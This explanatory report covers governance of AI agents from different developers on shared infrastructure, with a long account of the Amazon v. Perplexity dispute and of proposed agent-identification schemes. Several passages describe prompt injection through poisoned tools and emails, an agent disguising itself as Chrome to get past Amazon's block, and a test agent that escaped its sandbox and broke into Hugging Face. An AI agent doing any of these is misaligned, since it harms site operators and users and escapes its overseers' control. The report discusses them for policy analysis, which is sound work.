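# Governing independently built AI agents that share infrastructure

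## Why one developer's safety does not protect others

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and take actions, such as browsing a website, buying a product or writing code, with little step-by-step direction from a person. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes an agent as working in a loop. A language model proposes the next step towards a goal, the software around the model carries out that step with the tools available, and the result returns to the model as input for the next round. An agent's next action therefore depends on what it has just read or received, which may well come from somebody else's agent.

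Any one agent involves several parties. The developer builds the model or the agent, the deployer puts it into use, and the principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. Operators run the websites, registries, payment networks and cloud services that the agent uses. When a traveller has an assistant book a flight, the traveller is the principal, a start-up may be the deployer, a large AI company may have developed the model, and the airline and the card network are operators. The AI company can test the model before release, and the start-up can limit how much the assistant spends, but neither can control other companies' agents that use the same booking page.

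That booking page is shared infrastructure, meaning a system that agents from many unrelated deployers use and can degrade or damage for one another. Other examples are code repositories, payment systems, cloud services and the public registries that agents fetch tools from. Agents increasingly supply this infrastructure as well as use it. Reid and colleagues cite research from the UK's AI Security Institute on tools that follow MCP, a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. The share of those tools with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later.

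It is uncertain how much traffic comes from agents. Figures are easier to find for bots, which include automated programs of every kind. Fortune (2026) reported that bots made 57.5% of webpage requests in June 2026, according to the internet security company Cloudflare, and The Stack later gave Cloudflare's figure as 60.5%. Thales, a French technology group, put bots at 53% of traffic in 2026 and says they overtook people in 2023. More than 20% of the web sits behind Cloudflare's network, according to Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear in *Content Independence Day, one year on*, but no company sees the whole web, and there is no standard way to count.

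Most bots are not agents. The security firm HUMAN Security found that AI-driven traffic nearly tripled in 2025, but according to *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*, programs that collect training data accounted for 68% of it and programs that gather data for immediate use for 32%. Agents that carry out tasks in a browser made up about 1.7%. AI bots of all kinds averaged just 4.2% of requests for web pages on Cloudflare's network that year, according to VPNCentral's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare's Web Page Traffic Data*. Agent traffic is growing fast, though. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) cite a Cloudflare figure of more than 1,700% growth in requests from AI agents, and The Next Web's *Dead internet theory becomes measurable fact as AI agents flood the web* gives nearly 8,000% in a year for agents that click, fill in forms and transact. Even after such growth, agents can still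 be a minority of bots because they started from so small a base, so the headline that bots outnumber people is poor evidence about agents. But agents' share of requests is a crude measure of their effects, since one payment or one change to a widely used program can matter more than a million page views.

Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent start-ups about agent deployment in mid-2026. Most agents either worked inside an organisation, on code or research that staff could check, or dealt with customers on a narrow task under strict limits. Firms rarely connected their agents to other agents on purpose. But consumers don't need a risk department's approval, and general-purpose agents such as OpenClaw already use services that firms designed for people. OpenClaw is an open-source program that can check in to flights and manage personal accounts. As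 a result, many encounters between the agents of unrelated owners are unplanned, and usually nobody has tested how those agents behave together.

A developer's ordinary safety work does not cover the risks that come from sharing infrastructure with other developers' agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that developers build and test AI systems in isolation, even though the systems will soon interact. A careful deployer can still be harmed if others overuse a shared resource or have weak security, or if a failure spreads through tools or models that everyone relies on. A remedy for one of these problems may do nothing for the others.

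### Overuse of a common-pool resource

A common-pool resource is one that is hard to keep people from using, and each user's consumption leaves less for the others. Fishing grounds are the standard example, but the definition also covers the capacity of a public website and the hours that volunteers have for reviewing contributions to an open-source project. In a small digital example from Reid and colleagues, an organisation allots its agents a fixed daily pool of credits for a paid online service. Each agent draws on the pool whenever a call would help its own task, and the credits run out long before the reset. Every task then stalls, including those of the agents that used the service sparingly. No agent has malfunctioned, and inspecting them one at a time would reveal nothing to correct.

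A website owner who requires a login and counts each user's requests makes the site much less like an open fishery and more like private property. But a site that stays open to the public must first tell agents from people, and an agent whose deployer does not declare it can use the page meant for humans. The puzzles that sites use to keep automated visitors out are becoming less effective as capable agents increasingly solve them.

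When agents draw on a shared resource, one deployer's restraint achieves little because others use whatever it leaves. Reid and colleagues also argue that, over repeated interactions, a deployer who configures an agent to respect the resource loses out to those who do not. They list measures that a deployer can take alone for most of the failures between organisations that they examine, but for the depletion of a shared resource they list only measures that the users would adopt by agreement or that whoever runs the infrastructure would take.

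### Interdependent security

In other cases, one party's weakness harms another. For example, an attacker can take over a poorly protected agent and use it to send malicious instructions to agents that trust it, some of which pass them on. Each party's risk therefore depends on the others' precautions as well as its own. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) showed how this affects the incentive to take precautions at all.

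A party has n neighbours, none of which has bought protection. The party's own weakness causes it a loss of L with probability p, and each neighbour independently passes on a loss with probability q. A loss happens at most once, so a second intrusion adds no damage. Protection costs c and completely removes the party's own weakness, but it does not reduce the risk from neighbours. Kunreuther and Heal apply this version of the model to computer networks, where one infected machine can infect all the rest.

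The chance that no neighbour passes anything on is (1 − q)^n. Only in that event does protection make a difference, because otherwise the loss arrives from outside anyway. When it does make a difference, it saves an expected pL. Protection is therefore worth buying only if

c < pL(1 − q)^n.

Suppose that L = 1,000, p = 0.2 and q = 0.02. These values are purely illustrative.

| Unprotected neighbours | Value of protection | Chance of loss with protection | Chance of loss without it |
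|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 0% | 20% |
| 10 | 163 | 18% | 35% |
| 50 | 73 | 64% | 71% |
| 100 | 27 | 87% | 89% |

A party with no unprotected neighbours should pay up to 200 for protection. With 100 unprotected neighbours, it should pay no more than about 27, because protection only lowers its chance of loss from 89% to 87%. As the number of unprotected neighbours grows without limit, the value of protection approaches zero. In this model, even a careful, well-informed firm will decline to buy protection if it considers only its own losses.

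Now suppose protection costs 100 and there are 101 identical parties, so that each has 100 neighbours. If nobody else buys protection, no party wants to buy it, and each faces an expected loss of about 894. If everybody else buys, each party wants to buy too, and each spends 100 and loses nothing. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, which means that no party gains by changing its own choice alone. Which one occurs depends on what the parties expect each other to do. Enough early buyers can lead the rest to buy, because protection is worth more than 100 to a party once no more than 34 of its neighbours remain unprotected. If protection costs between 200 and 894, the parties face a prisoner's dilemma, in which all of them would be better off if everyone bought, but none would buy even if all the others had. Assurances about what others will do cannot solve that problem.

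How much of this applies to AI agents depends on two things. The first is whether the harm can copy itself. Kunreuther and Heal began with airlines that decide whether to screen baggage, where a dangerous bag may transfer to another airline's plane. A bomb explodes only once, so adding airlines spreads the same danger across more of them. If q = 0.02 is the total chance that an unscreened airline passes on such a bag, each airline's risk from the others stays near 2% however many there are, and screening is still worth about 196. Malicious text takes almost no effort to copy and can affect every agent that reads it, like the computer virus. A stolen single-use payment token is more like the bag.

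The other feature is whether a precaution also protects against what neighbours send. Vaccination does, and Kunreuther and Heal point out that it reverses the incentive, because people have more reason to get the vaccine when fewer others have had it. Testing one's own agent for faults resembles baggage screening. Filtering incoming messages for hidden instructions is more like an imperfect vaccine. If a filter halved q to 0.01 in the example, a party with 100 unprotected neighbours would still face a 63% chance of loss from outside.

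Nobody has good estimates of p and q for agents, but some evidence suggests that weak neighbours are common. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) cites a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in which 74% of organisations gave AI agents more privileges than necessary and only 22% applied access-control frameworks consistently. Excess privileges let an intruder do more with a compromised agent, though they are not the same as the unprotected state in the model.

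### Failures that spread through shared tools and models

The neighbours in that model fail independently, but agents that rely on the same tool or AI model may fail together from a single cause. Reid and colleagues describe how this could happen through a registry. An attacker slips a routine-looking update into a popular tool, such as a market data feed. The tool still returns the expected data, but with instructions hidden in it, and within hours those instructions are affecting agents in dozens of organisations that have no dealings with each other. The victims may all have vetted their own agents carefully, but they all depend on a tool that none of them owns.

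A shared model is a dependency of the same kind, and it is harder to avoid because many deployers build on the products of a few developers. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), Nagaraj and Lee, two economists in the Federal Reserve system, treat it as a problem of diversification. An investor who holds many unrelated assets can expect most of the individual mishaps to cancel out. If every agent runs on one model, however, a flaw in that model affects them all, and Nagaraj and Lee prove that the expected loss in the worst cases has a floor that adding more agents cannot lower. They also find that parties linked by contagion underinvest in prevention, as in Kunreuther and Heal's model. They conclude that dependence on any single model has to be reduced in advance, because monitoring and later detection cannot remove the floor. The claim about monitoring and detection assumes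 that review cannot intercept the irreversible action, which is true of only some actions, and the paper's numerical values are illustrative.

Buying from different developers helps less than one might hope, because their models can evidently make the same mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite Kim and colleagues' evaluation of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

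### How far a deployer's control reaches

Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers according to the least governance that any two interacting agents have in common.

Under singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent. It sets their goals and permissions, controls the medium they communicate through, and can inspect or stop any of them. It also bears all the losses, which removes the incentive problem. A single owner of the 101 parties in the example would spend 10,100 on protection to avoid expected losses of about 90,000, and would not have to predict anyone else's choices.

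Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents into a common environment, such as an online marketplace, under rules that they agree among themselves or that the operator sets. Each deployer still governs its own agents and can require human approval before they make large commitments, but joint tests, limits on total use and monitoring across all participants depend on the agreement or the operator. Once an agent has sent money or data to another organisation, its deployer cannot get them back without that organisation's cooperation, a dispute procedure or a court.

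In open environments, no common framework binds the agents. A deployer can restrict its agent to a few tools and a narrow goal, cap its spending and rate of action, and treat every other agent as a possible attacker. These precautions make the agent safer to run but less useful. Alternatively, the deployer can give its agent more freedom but have it deal only with agents that follow the same voluntary standards. Reid and colleagues call this arrangement polycentric governance, and most of the infrastructure for it is still immature. In both cases, the deployer controls only its own agents.

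A firm can move to a different governance tier without noticing. A help desk built for human callers falls under singular governance only until a customer sends an agent to make the call. Reid and colleagues stress that the tier depends on where an organisation chooses to operate, and a more capable model does not change it. Better engineering by one developer therefore does not bring anyone else's agents under control.

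There are six main views on what should protect others from a harmful agent. Some people would rely on existing law and on operators' and deployers' own defences. Others, including Gillian Hadfield and Dan Hendrycks, want agents to carry identifiers so that an injured party can trace an agent to a responsible person or organisation. A more demanding proposal is that operators should admit only agents that meet certain conditions, such as evidence of testing or limits on what the agent may do. Those most concerned with overuse would restrict use through rate limits, quotas and prices. Advocates of liability and insurance would make the parties responsible for a harmful agent pay for the damage, which would give them a reason to prevent it. Others would let the people who share a system set its rules, because they think those people know best what it can bear.

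## The case for relying on existing law and self-defence

People who would rely on existing law see an agent as its user's tool, like a browser. The user and the firm that supplies the agent must already obey the law on fraud, contracts, consumer protection and personal data, and website owners who don't want automated visitors can take their own precautions. If agents also needed permission, large platforms would in practice decide which tools their customers could use.

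The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, made this argument to a federal appeals court in April 2026, together with Firefox maker Mozilla and three other organisations. *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) concerns Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity whose optional Assistant can shop for users.

Comet has three parts. An ordinary browser on the user's computer requests web pages and displays them. The Assistant, inside the browser, reads the displayed page and acts on it when the user asks. Perplexity's servers determine what the Assistant should do next. Only the browser contacts the shop, and it keeps the user's password on the user's computer. EFF concludes that the user visits the shop, while Perplexity only supplies the tool, like the maker of any other browser.

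A rule that let sites forbid such a tool would be hard to limit to AI. Password managers and screen readers also change how people use a site, and their developers could face the same legal threat. In 2020 Facebook invoked anti-hacking laws against the developers of Friendly, a small alternative browser. EFF also cites a study of Airbnb in which researchers used automated browsers to send inquiries to hosts. Hosts were 16% less likely to accept guests with distinctively African American names than otherwise identical guests with distinctively white names. A platform with a veto over automated tools could block such research.

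EFF also worries about competition. Amazon's own shopping assistant, Rufus, covers only products sold on Amazon, whereas Comet can compare prices across shops. EFF cites an estimate that consumers pay $7.3 billion a year more for flights because airlines have undermined fare-comparison services. This is a single estimate for one industry, cited in a brief that argues one side of a case. But Amazon clearly has a commercial interest. It restricted AI bots from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in August 2025, according to PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute*, and it was also testing a "Buy For Me" feature that buys from other companies' websites.

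### Amazon v. Perplexity

The dispute goes back to November 2024, when Perplexity bought goods for its customers through a few Amazon accounts it managed. Writing on Amazon's behalf, Kaba (2025) said in *Demand to Cease and Desist* that Perplexity then agreed to keep agents out of the store until the companies had settled terms. In August 2025 Amazon noticed Comet's Assistant operating in the store through a browser that identified itself as Google Chrome. According to PPC Land's summary of Amazon's complaint, in *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a barrier on 19 August, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got round it.

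Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 federal law against breaking into computers, and a similar Californian statute. Amazon argued that its customers could not give Perplexity a permission that Amazon itself had refused. It had a precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which an appeals court held a company liable for collecting Facebook users' data, with their consent, after Facebook had told it to stop. Perplexity replied publicly that Amazon "does not believe in your right to hire labor", as Customer Experience Dive reported.

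On 9 March 2026 the district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while the case continues. According to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court thought Amazon was likely to win because Amazon had not authorised the access, even if its customers had.

Perplexity appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user could be seen as handing a key to Perplexity, which then enters Amazon's computers itself, according to a Reuters report carried by Stockopedia.

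The panel decided otherwise on 4 August. The CFAA applies to whoever intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The panel took "whoever" to mean a person and held that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". It then had to decide whether the user or Perplexity accessed Amazon's servers. Under an earlier Supreme Court ruling, accessing a computer means entering it or some part of it. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, reports that the Assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers and receives navigation instructions in return. The panel held that this exchange does not by itself mean that Perplexity enters Amazon's servers, so it is the user who accesses them. The Californian claim failed for the same reason, even though that statute defines access more broadly.

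The panel also worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to criminal liability, and courts resolve doubts about criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. The court added that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Perplexity thus won as the maker of a tool, which fits poorly with its public talk of hiring labour, because an employee is a person who can trespass.

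According to FindLaw, Amazon asked the full court on 18 August to rehear the case, and the court refused on 10 September. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law instead. In *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, Constantin (2026) reports that the complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. Because the panel confined its holding to the record before it, new facts about how Comet works could also reopen the hacking claim. On the evening of 20 September, Amazon had started to block Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message that unauthorised agents violate the conditions of use the customers had agreed to.

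### What the ruling leaves open

The panel said it was not setting out a wider legal regime for agents. It left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). It also noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Even EFF accepts that Amazon might have other viable claims. This was the first federal appeals court to consider how the CFAA applies to agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), so courts elsewhere in the country may disagree.

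Whether the law treats the user or the developer as the visitor may depend heavily on where an agent runs. Comet works through the user's own browser. An agent that logs in from its developer's servers looks more like a visitor sent by the developer, and this is even more true of the accounts that Perplexity managed in 2024. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on McCarthy's article, expects courts to examine what a supplier does to help its users. At some point, which nobody has yet defined, the supplier becomes the legally relevant actor. Goldman recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster defeated RMG, a supplier of software that brokers used to grab scarce tickets. On his reading, the brokers ran the software themselves, but RMG kept helping them, for example by relaying their requests through many internet addresses to avoid blocks.

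If the agent is only a tool, responsibility shifts towards the user, and Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue Perplexity's users. If courts enforce every site's ban on agents, people risk liability in everyday life unless they check the terms of each service they visit. But a site owner who has clearly refused agents has no legal recourse if courts won't enforce the ban.

The tool argument is weakest when an agent does something harmful that no person chose, which an ordinary tool cannot do. In the summer of 2026, an agent that OpenAI was testing found an unknown software flaw, escaped from its isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a repository for AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had broken into other companies' systems during security tests. According to Mike Masnick's Techdirt article *Ninth Circuit* (2026), commentators generally think neither company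 is likely to have violated the CFAA, partly because the statute requires intentional access and no person decided to break in. Victims may still have a claim for negligence, but the criminal law meant to deter break-ins does little in these cases.

### Existing law in Britain

British regulators also start from existing law, but they expect more of developers before launch. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the data protection regulator (ICO) and the communications regulator (Ofcom). Its paper *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (30 October 2026) explains how existing rules apply to personal AI agents.

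On 16 November the regulators wrote jointly to the Chancellor and three other ministers. According to DRCF (2026), the letter updates ministers on the regulators' shared work and sets out what they expect of firms that bring personal agents to market. *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026) reports that the regulators want these firms to approach them "early and openly". They wrote that some firms have done so, but that engagement "has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators".

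In finance, existing law can require permission. The FCA published its expectations for agents in financial services on 24 November, in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). It warned technology firms that calling themselves providers does not remove the need for authorisation, according to Stan (2026), in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*. Relying on existing law is therefore a different policy from requiring no permission. The two have the same result for an agent that buys toilet paper, but perhaps not for one that manages savings.

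Existing law also has gaps where no regulator has taken the lead. Loosemore complains that no senior figure in the British government has published a position on agents that use public services on citizens' behalf, where a mistake can be harder to fix than a bad purchase.

### Amazon's security argument

Amazon's security argument matters independently of its interests as a retailer. An attacker can hijack an agent through prompt injection, by hiding instructions in text the agent reads. Kaba cited security reports that a single click could make Comet steal data, and that Comet would open the link in an obvious phishing email and ask its user for bank details. When such an agent poses as Chrome, Amazon cannot tell which sessions to monitor more closely. Kaba added that Perplexity's terms gave the company broad rights to collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility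 for their security.

Perplexity answers that Comet stores credentials only on the user's device (Digital Commerce 360, 2025), and EFF describes the system the same way. If so, Perplexity cannot leak the passwords, but an attacker may not need them. After a customer logs in, Amazon's server sends the browser a cookie, a string of characters that identifies the customer on later visits. The Assistant can then act in the account without seeing the password, and so can an attacker who controls the Assistant.

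A better reply is that identification would not solve the problem. Amazon could tell from a label that Comet was present, but not whether Comet was obeying its user or an attacker. It could then add extra checks or block the agent. Amazon says it told Perplexity in August 2025 both that agents must act transparently and that Comet was not permitted in the store. A developer that expects its agent to be blocked if identified has a strong reason to disguise it, and the disguise makes the site harder to secure.

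Chaffer, in *On the Institutional Origins of the Agentic Web*, agrees with Amazon on identification but would not let platforms alone set the terms. Some of Amazon's objections go beyond security. Kaba complained, for example, that Comet may miss the best price and does not offer to add a product to an existing delivery. These drawbacks mainly affect customers who chose Comet and can stop using it, so they are a weak reason to give Amazon a veto.

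### What a site can stop alone, and who pays

A site has the most control over harmful actions that pass through its own systems. A shop can ask customers to confirm any order to a new address, and a bank can hold a suspicious transfer. Neither needs to know whether the request came from a person, an obedient agent or a hijacked one. However, the confirmation check fails if the agent can also read the message that asks for confirmation.

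Keeping agents out altogether is harder, because the site must first tell them from people. According to Masnick, Perplexity avoided Amazon's block by not sending an identifying user-agent string, the line of text that normally shows a site what browser is visiting. Privacy tools and testing software routinely do the same, so a missing identifier is weak evidence that a visitor is an agent. Yet Amazon blocked Muse, which Amazon says does not identify itself either. A large site can evidently detect some disguised agents, at least until their developers adapt.

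Detection also produces false alarms. Suppose agents make 20,000 of a site's million visits, and a filter blocks 95% of those visits but also 1% of visits by people. It will block 19,000 agent visits and 9,800 human visits, so about a third of the blocked visits are human. Some of the people blocked will be using the screen readers and privacy tools that EFF wants to protect.

Other harms start outside the operator's system or come from the combined activity of many agents. If an agent picks up a malicious instruction from an email and then places an order, the shop sees a normal order from a regular customer. The shop cannot repair the agent or filter the email. Limits on each account also do not fully prevent overuse. If 50,000 people each have an agent check a ticket page once a minute, no single account's activity is unusual, but the site receives more than 800 requests a second. The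 operator must then turn visitors away or buy more capacity.

The site pays for most of this defence. Kaba described how Amazon had to trace Comet's activity and build countermeasures, then repeat the work when Perplexity got round them. Chaffer notes that Amazon also alleges it had the expense of filtering out advertising views generated by the agent rather than by people. Customers are inconvenienced too, by extra checks and mistaken blocks. The developer whose agent prompted the work bears little of the cost unless the site wins in court. Economists call this an externality, a cost that falls on people other than the one whose choice produced it. Amazon's spending overstates the externality, though, because some of it went on excluding a tool that its own customers wanted to use.

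Amazon can afford security engineers and a year of litigation, but the volunteers who run a code repository may face the same agents and can afford neither. Many small sites will buy protection from a company such as Cloudflare, whose settings then determine which agents can reach thousands of sites. Relying on self-defence can therefore create a very large gatekeeper, even though the policy is meant to avoid gatekeepers.

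## The case for identifying agents

An agent identifier is a verifiable credential that distinguishes one agent from others and can link it to a responsible person or organisation. Investigators eventually traced the Hugging Face break-in to OpenAI without an identifier. However, Hadfield and colleagues warn that a malicious deployer could hide its involvement, and that an agent with no principal might run on poorly monitored computers, which would leave victims with nobody to sue.

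The argument for putting attribution first is that many other remedies depend on it. A court needs a defendant, and a ban has to apply to the same party when that party returns. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) notes that an AI agent is not a legal entity and proposes identity binding, which means authenticating a person or company and linking that identity to an agent or its actions, much as a number plate links a car to a driver. The link could help prove that an agent made a contract for a particular principal. It could also encourage honest business. For example, people get into strangers' cars partly because the ride-hailing company has checked who the drivers are.

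Other tools can be built before attribution. Chan and colleagues take no stance on what to build first, but they note that identifiers are useful only if other parties recognise them, whereas a tool that undoes an agent's mistakes helps even its first adopter. Attribution is essential mainly for remedies applied to a person after the harm, such as compensation and exclusion. It also matters more when the stakes are high. Hadfield and colleagues want stricter requirements for more consequential actions, just as people need identification to open a bank account but not to pay cash.

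### What an identifier can prove

"Who is this agent?" can mean which software is acting, whom it is acting for, or what it has authority to do. Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026), in *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency*, separate these questions and also ask how long the authority lasts and whether anyone can revoke it. Suppose a start-up's assistant asks an airline for a £300 ticket. The airline may be certain that the request came from the start-up's software, but the person instructing the assistant may have stolen a customer's account. Or the customer may be genuine but have set a £200 spending limit.

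*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted its authority. Even proof of all of this would not expose a hijacked agent, because its credentials are still valid.

### One signed request

Web Bot Auth, a draft internet standard, mainly addresses the question about software. Meunier, of Cloudflare, and Major, of Google, set out the September version in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). The standard uses pairs of cryptographic keys. The holder of a private key can produce signatures that anyone can check with the matching public key. In the airline example, a request would go through four steps.

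1. The start-up publishes its public keys at a fixed address on its website and keeps the private keys secret.
2. When the assistant requests a page from the airline, its software signs the request. The signature covers at least the airline's domain name, the start-up's address, a fingerprint of the key, and the times when the signature begins and ceases to be valid. Three extra lines in the request carry the signature, a list of what it covers and the start-up's address.
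3. The airline's server, or a proxy in front of it, fetches the public keys from that address unless it already has a copy, and checks the signature. The request counts as verified, invalid or, if the server cannot get the key, unverified.
4. The airline decides what to do. It can admit, slow down or block everything from that address, and the draft leaves the choice to the airline.

Web Bot Auth is better than the older methods. Anyone can copy a user-agent string, and agents on rented cloud servers may use IP addresses that belong to the cloud company. Agreeing a password with every site on the web is impractical. Web Bot Auth needs no prior agreement, and the start-up can replace its keys without losing its reputation, because sites link its reputation to its web address rather than its keys.

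But a valid signature proves only that someone with a key from that address signed those parts of the request. Meunier and Major stress that it does not establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. The minimum signature does not cover the page requested or the content of the request. Someone who copied a signed request to view an airline's timetable could therefore reuse the signature on a request to buy a ticket from the same airline until the signature expired. The draft recommends that signatures last no more than 24 hours. Agents can also sign the page and the content, but the draft does not require them to.

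The draft also doesn't prevent an agent from abandoning its address and starting again under a new one. Meunier and Major designed it for "honest clients that want to be recognised across requests". Signing is voluntary, like compliance with robots.txt, the file in which site owners ask crawlers to keep out. Most web requests are unsigned, so a missing signature is not evidence of bad intent, and a site that blocked all unsigned requests would shut out its human visitors. Comet's disguise as Chrome suggests that developers have a reason to sign only where sites treat their agents better for signing.

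### Delegated credentials

To show whom an agent acts for and with what authority, the principal has to sign a delegation. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes extending OAuth and OpenID Connect, the protocols behind buttons such as "Sign in with Google", to support this. If an assistant were buying a plane ticket for a customer, the airline would receive three linked tokens. The first identifies the customer and comes from a service where the customer already has an account. The second describes the assistant. The third is the delegation, signed by the customer, which states what the assistant may do and until when, such as buy one ticket to Lisbon for at most £200 by Friday. The airline could then reject a £300 order without asking anyone.

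An instruction like "find me a sensible flight" is harder to check than a price limit. South and colleagues suggest translating such instructions into formal permissions that the user can review, though this may lose some of their meaning.

Identification is also difficult when agents work in chains, as when an assistant uses a browser that a different company runs on its own servers. Web Bot Auth leaves delegation to a later specification, and Meunier and Major illustrate the gap with a user called Alice. Her agent signs a request, and a remote browser adds its own signature and forwards it. The site can tell that the browser forwarded a request signed by Alice's agent, but not that the agent authorised the browser to act on its behalf.

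### Pseudonyms held by a registry

A customer whose name goes to every site can be tracked across the web. Hadfield and colleagues describe an alternative designed at an August 2026 workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies, standards bodies and regulators. The agent registers with a third party, which records the agent's principal and gives the agent a pairwise pseudonymous identifier. Like a number plate, the identifier means little by itself. In existing login systems, "pairwise" means that each site gets a different identifier for the same user, so sites cannot easily combine their records.

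How much a site learns about an agent depends on the stakes. The site can ignore identity, confirm only that the agent's identifier exists, or ask the registry for parts of an agent profile. The profile would list the AI models the agent uses, the tests those models have undergone, the agent's provider and principal, the scope of its authority and who approved it.

The principal's name can be disclosed in two ways. The agent may let a site see it, for example when a bank would otherwise refuse a large transfer. If the agent has caused harm, a neutral party that holds the name in escrow can release it through due process.

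It is unclear what someone should have to do to find out who is behind an agent. Hadfield and colleagues write that counterparties could trace an agent by sending requests to the registry "as necessary", which might mean with a court order or just a complaint. Chan and colleagues, who suggest a similar intermediary, leave open who should be able to obtain names and under what conditions. Someone who loses £50 to an agent will probably never learn whose it was if that takes a lawsuit, but if a complaint is enough, a company could unmask its critics.

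Pseudonyms also make it harder for sites to warn each other. An airline that bans an agent cannot alert a hotel, because the hotel knows the agent by a different identifier and only the registry can connect the two.

Hadfield and colleagues say the scheme needs no new legislation or government body and could begin with voluntary adoption by industry. Voluntary adoption may be enough for deployers who want other people to trust their agents, but a malicious deployer has no reason to register unless sites turn unregistered agents away.

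### Copies, self-hosted agents and stolen keys

People usually keep one identity for life, but a deployer can copy an agent in an instant. Hadfield and colleagues want identifiers that work for agents that split into different versions or merge, and for agents that exist for 20 milliseconds or 20 years. Chan and colleagues would give each instance an identifier, meaning each running agent with its own user, memory and tools. If an agent splits a harmful task among sub-agents, their identifiers could lead back to the original agent. Web Bot Auth is coarser. If all of a provider's agents sign with the same key, a site cannot tell one misbehaving copy from thousands of harmless ones.

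Copies also make spending limits harder to enforce. If an assistant with £200 to spend makes ten copies, and each presents the same delegation to a different shop, the customer could end up with bills for £2,000. Someone has to keep a running total or give each copy a smaller allowance.

An agent such as OpenClaw that runs on its owner's computer may have no provider to sign for it. The owner can publish a key on a personal website, but other sites will not recognise the address, and Meunier and Major warn that a key tied to one individual makes that person easier to track. Chan and colleagues point out that checks on developers and cloud companies don't solve the problem either if many users modify and deploy their own agents. Hobbyists may therefore have to sign through a large company before sites will admit their agents, which would bring back the gatekeepers that EFF fears.

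Web Bot Auth has no way to revoke a stolen key immediately. The owner can delete the key from the published list, but sites may keep accepting it until their stored copies of the list expire, which takes up to 24 hours in the draft's sample configuration. Under the draft, a site that cannot reach the list should keep using its stored copy, because otherwise one provider's outage would disable that provider's agents everywhere. Delegations involve a similar trade-off. A token that lasts five minutes limits the damage from theft, but the agent must keep renewing it, so its work stops if the issuer goes offline.

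Identifiers also create risks. According to Chan and colleagues, attackers could use leaked records to learn which agents are worth attacking and which sites those agents visit often, and therefore where to hide malicious instructions. Less anonymity could also deter whistleblowers. Hadfield and colleagues add that people may have to prove that they are not agents, which would inconvenience even those who never use one.

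### The missing issuer

No institution yet issues agent identifiers that sites everywhere accept. Reid and colleagues say their recommended controls depend on things that are still missing, including agent identity standards. One possible model is Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that gives websites the certificates they need for encrypted connections. It charges nothing and automates the whole process, so even a hobbyist can get a certificate in minutes.

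The Let's Encrypt model fits some kinds of identifier better than others. Let's Encrypt checks only that an applicant controls a domain, which software can test in seconds, so a fraudster who controls a domain can get a certificate too. An issuer that promises to help victims find the person responsible would have to check legal identities, which costs more and gives fraudsters a reason to forge documents.

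Such an issuer would also need a reason to be strict. Chan and colleagues point to TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without any checking. They cite evidence that the websites it certified were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones. Blycha and colleagues instead propose an independent legal registry in which government has a role.

### Sybil attacks

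In a Sybil attack, one party uses many false identities to gain influence or escape per-identity limits. Chan and colleagues give the example of a person who generated music synthetically, streamed it from fake accounts and defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, soon had roughly 1.5 million registered agents. The security company Wiz found that they belonged to only about 17,000 people, an average of 88 agents each. Owning many agents becomes a problem when a site treats each agent as a separate person, for example by counting their votes or by giving each of them its own allowance of requests.

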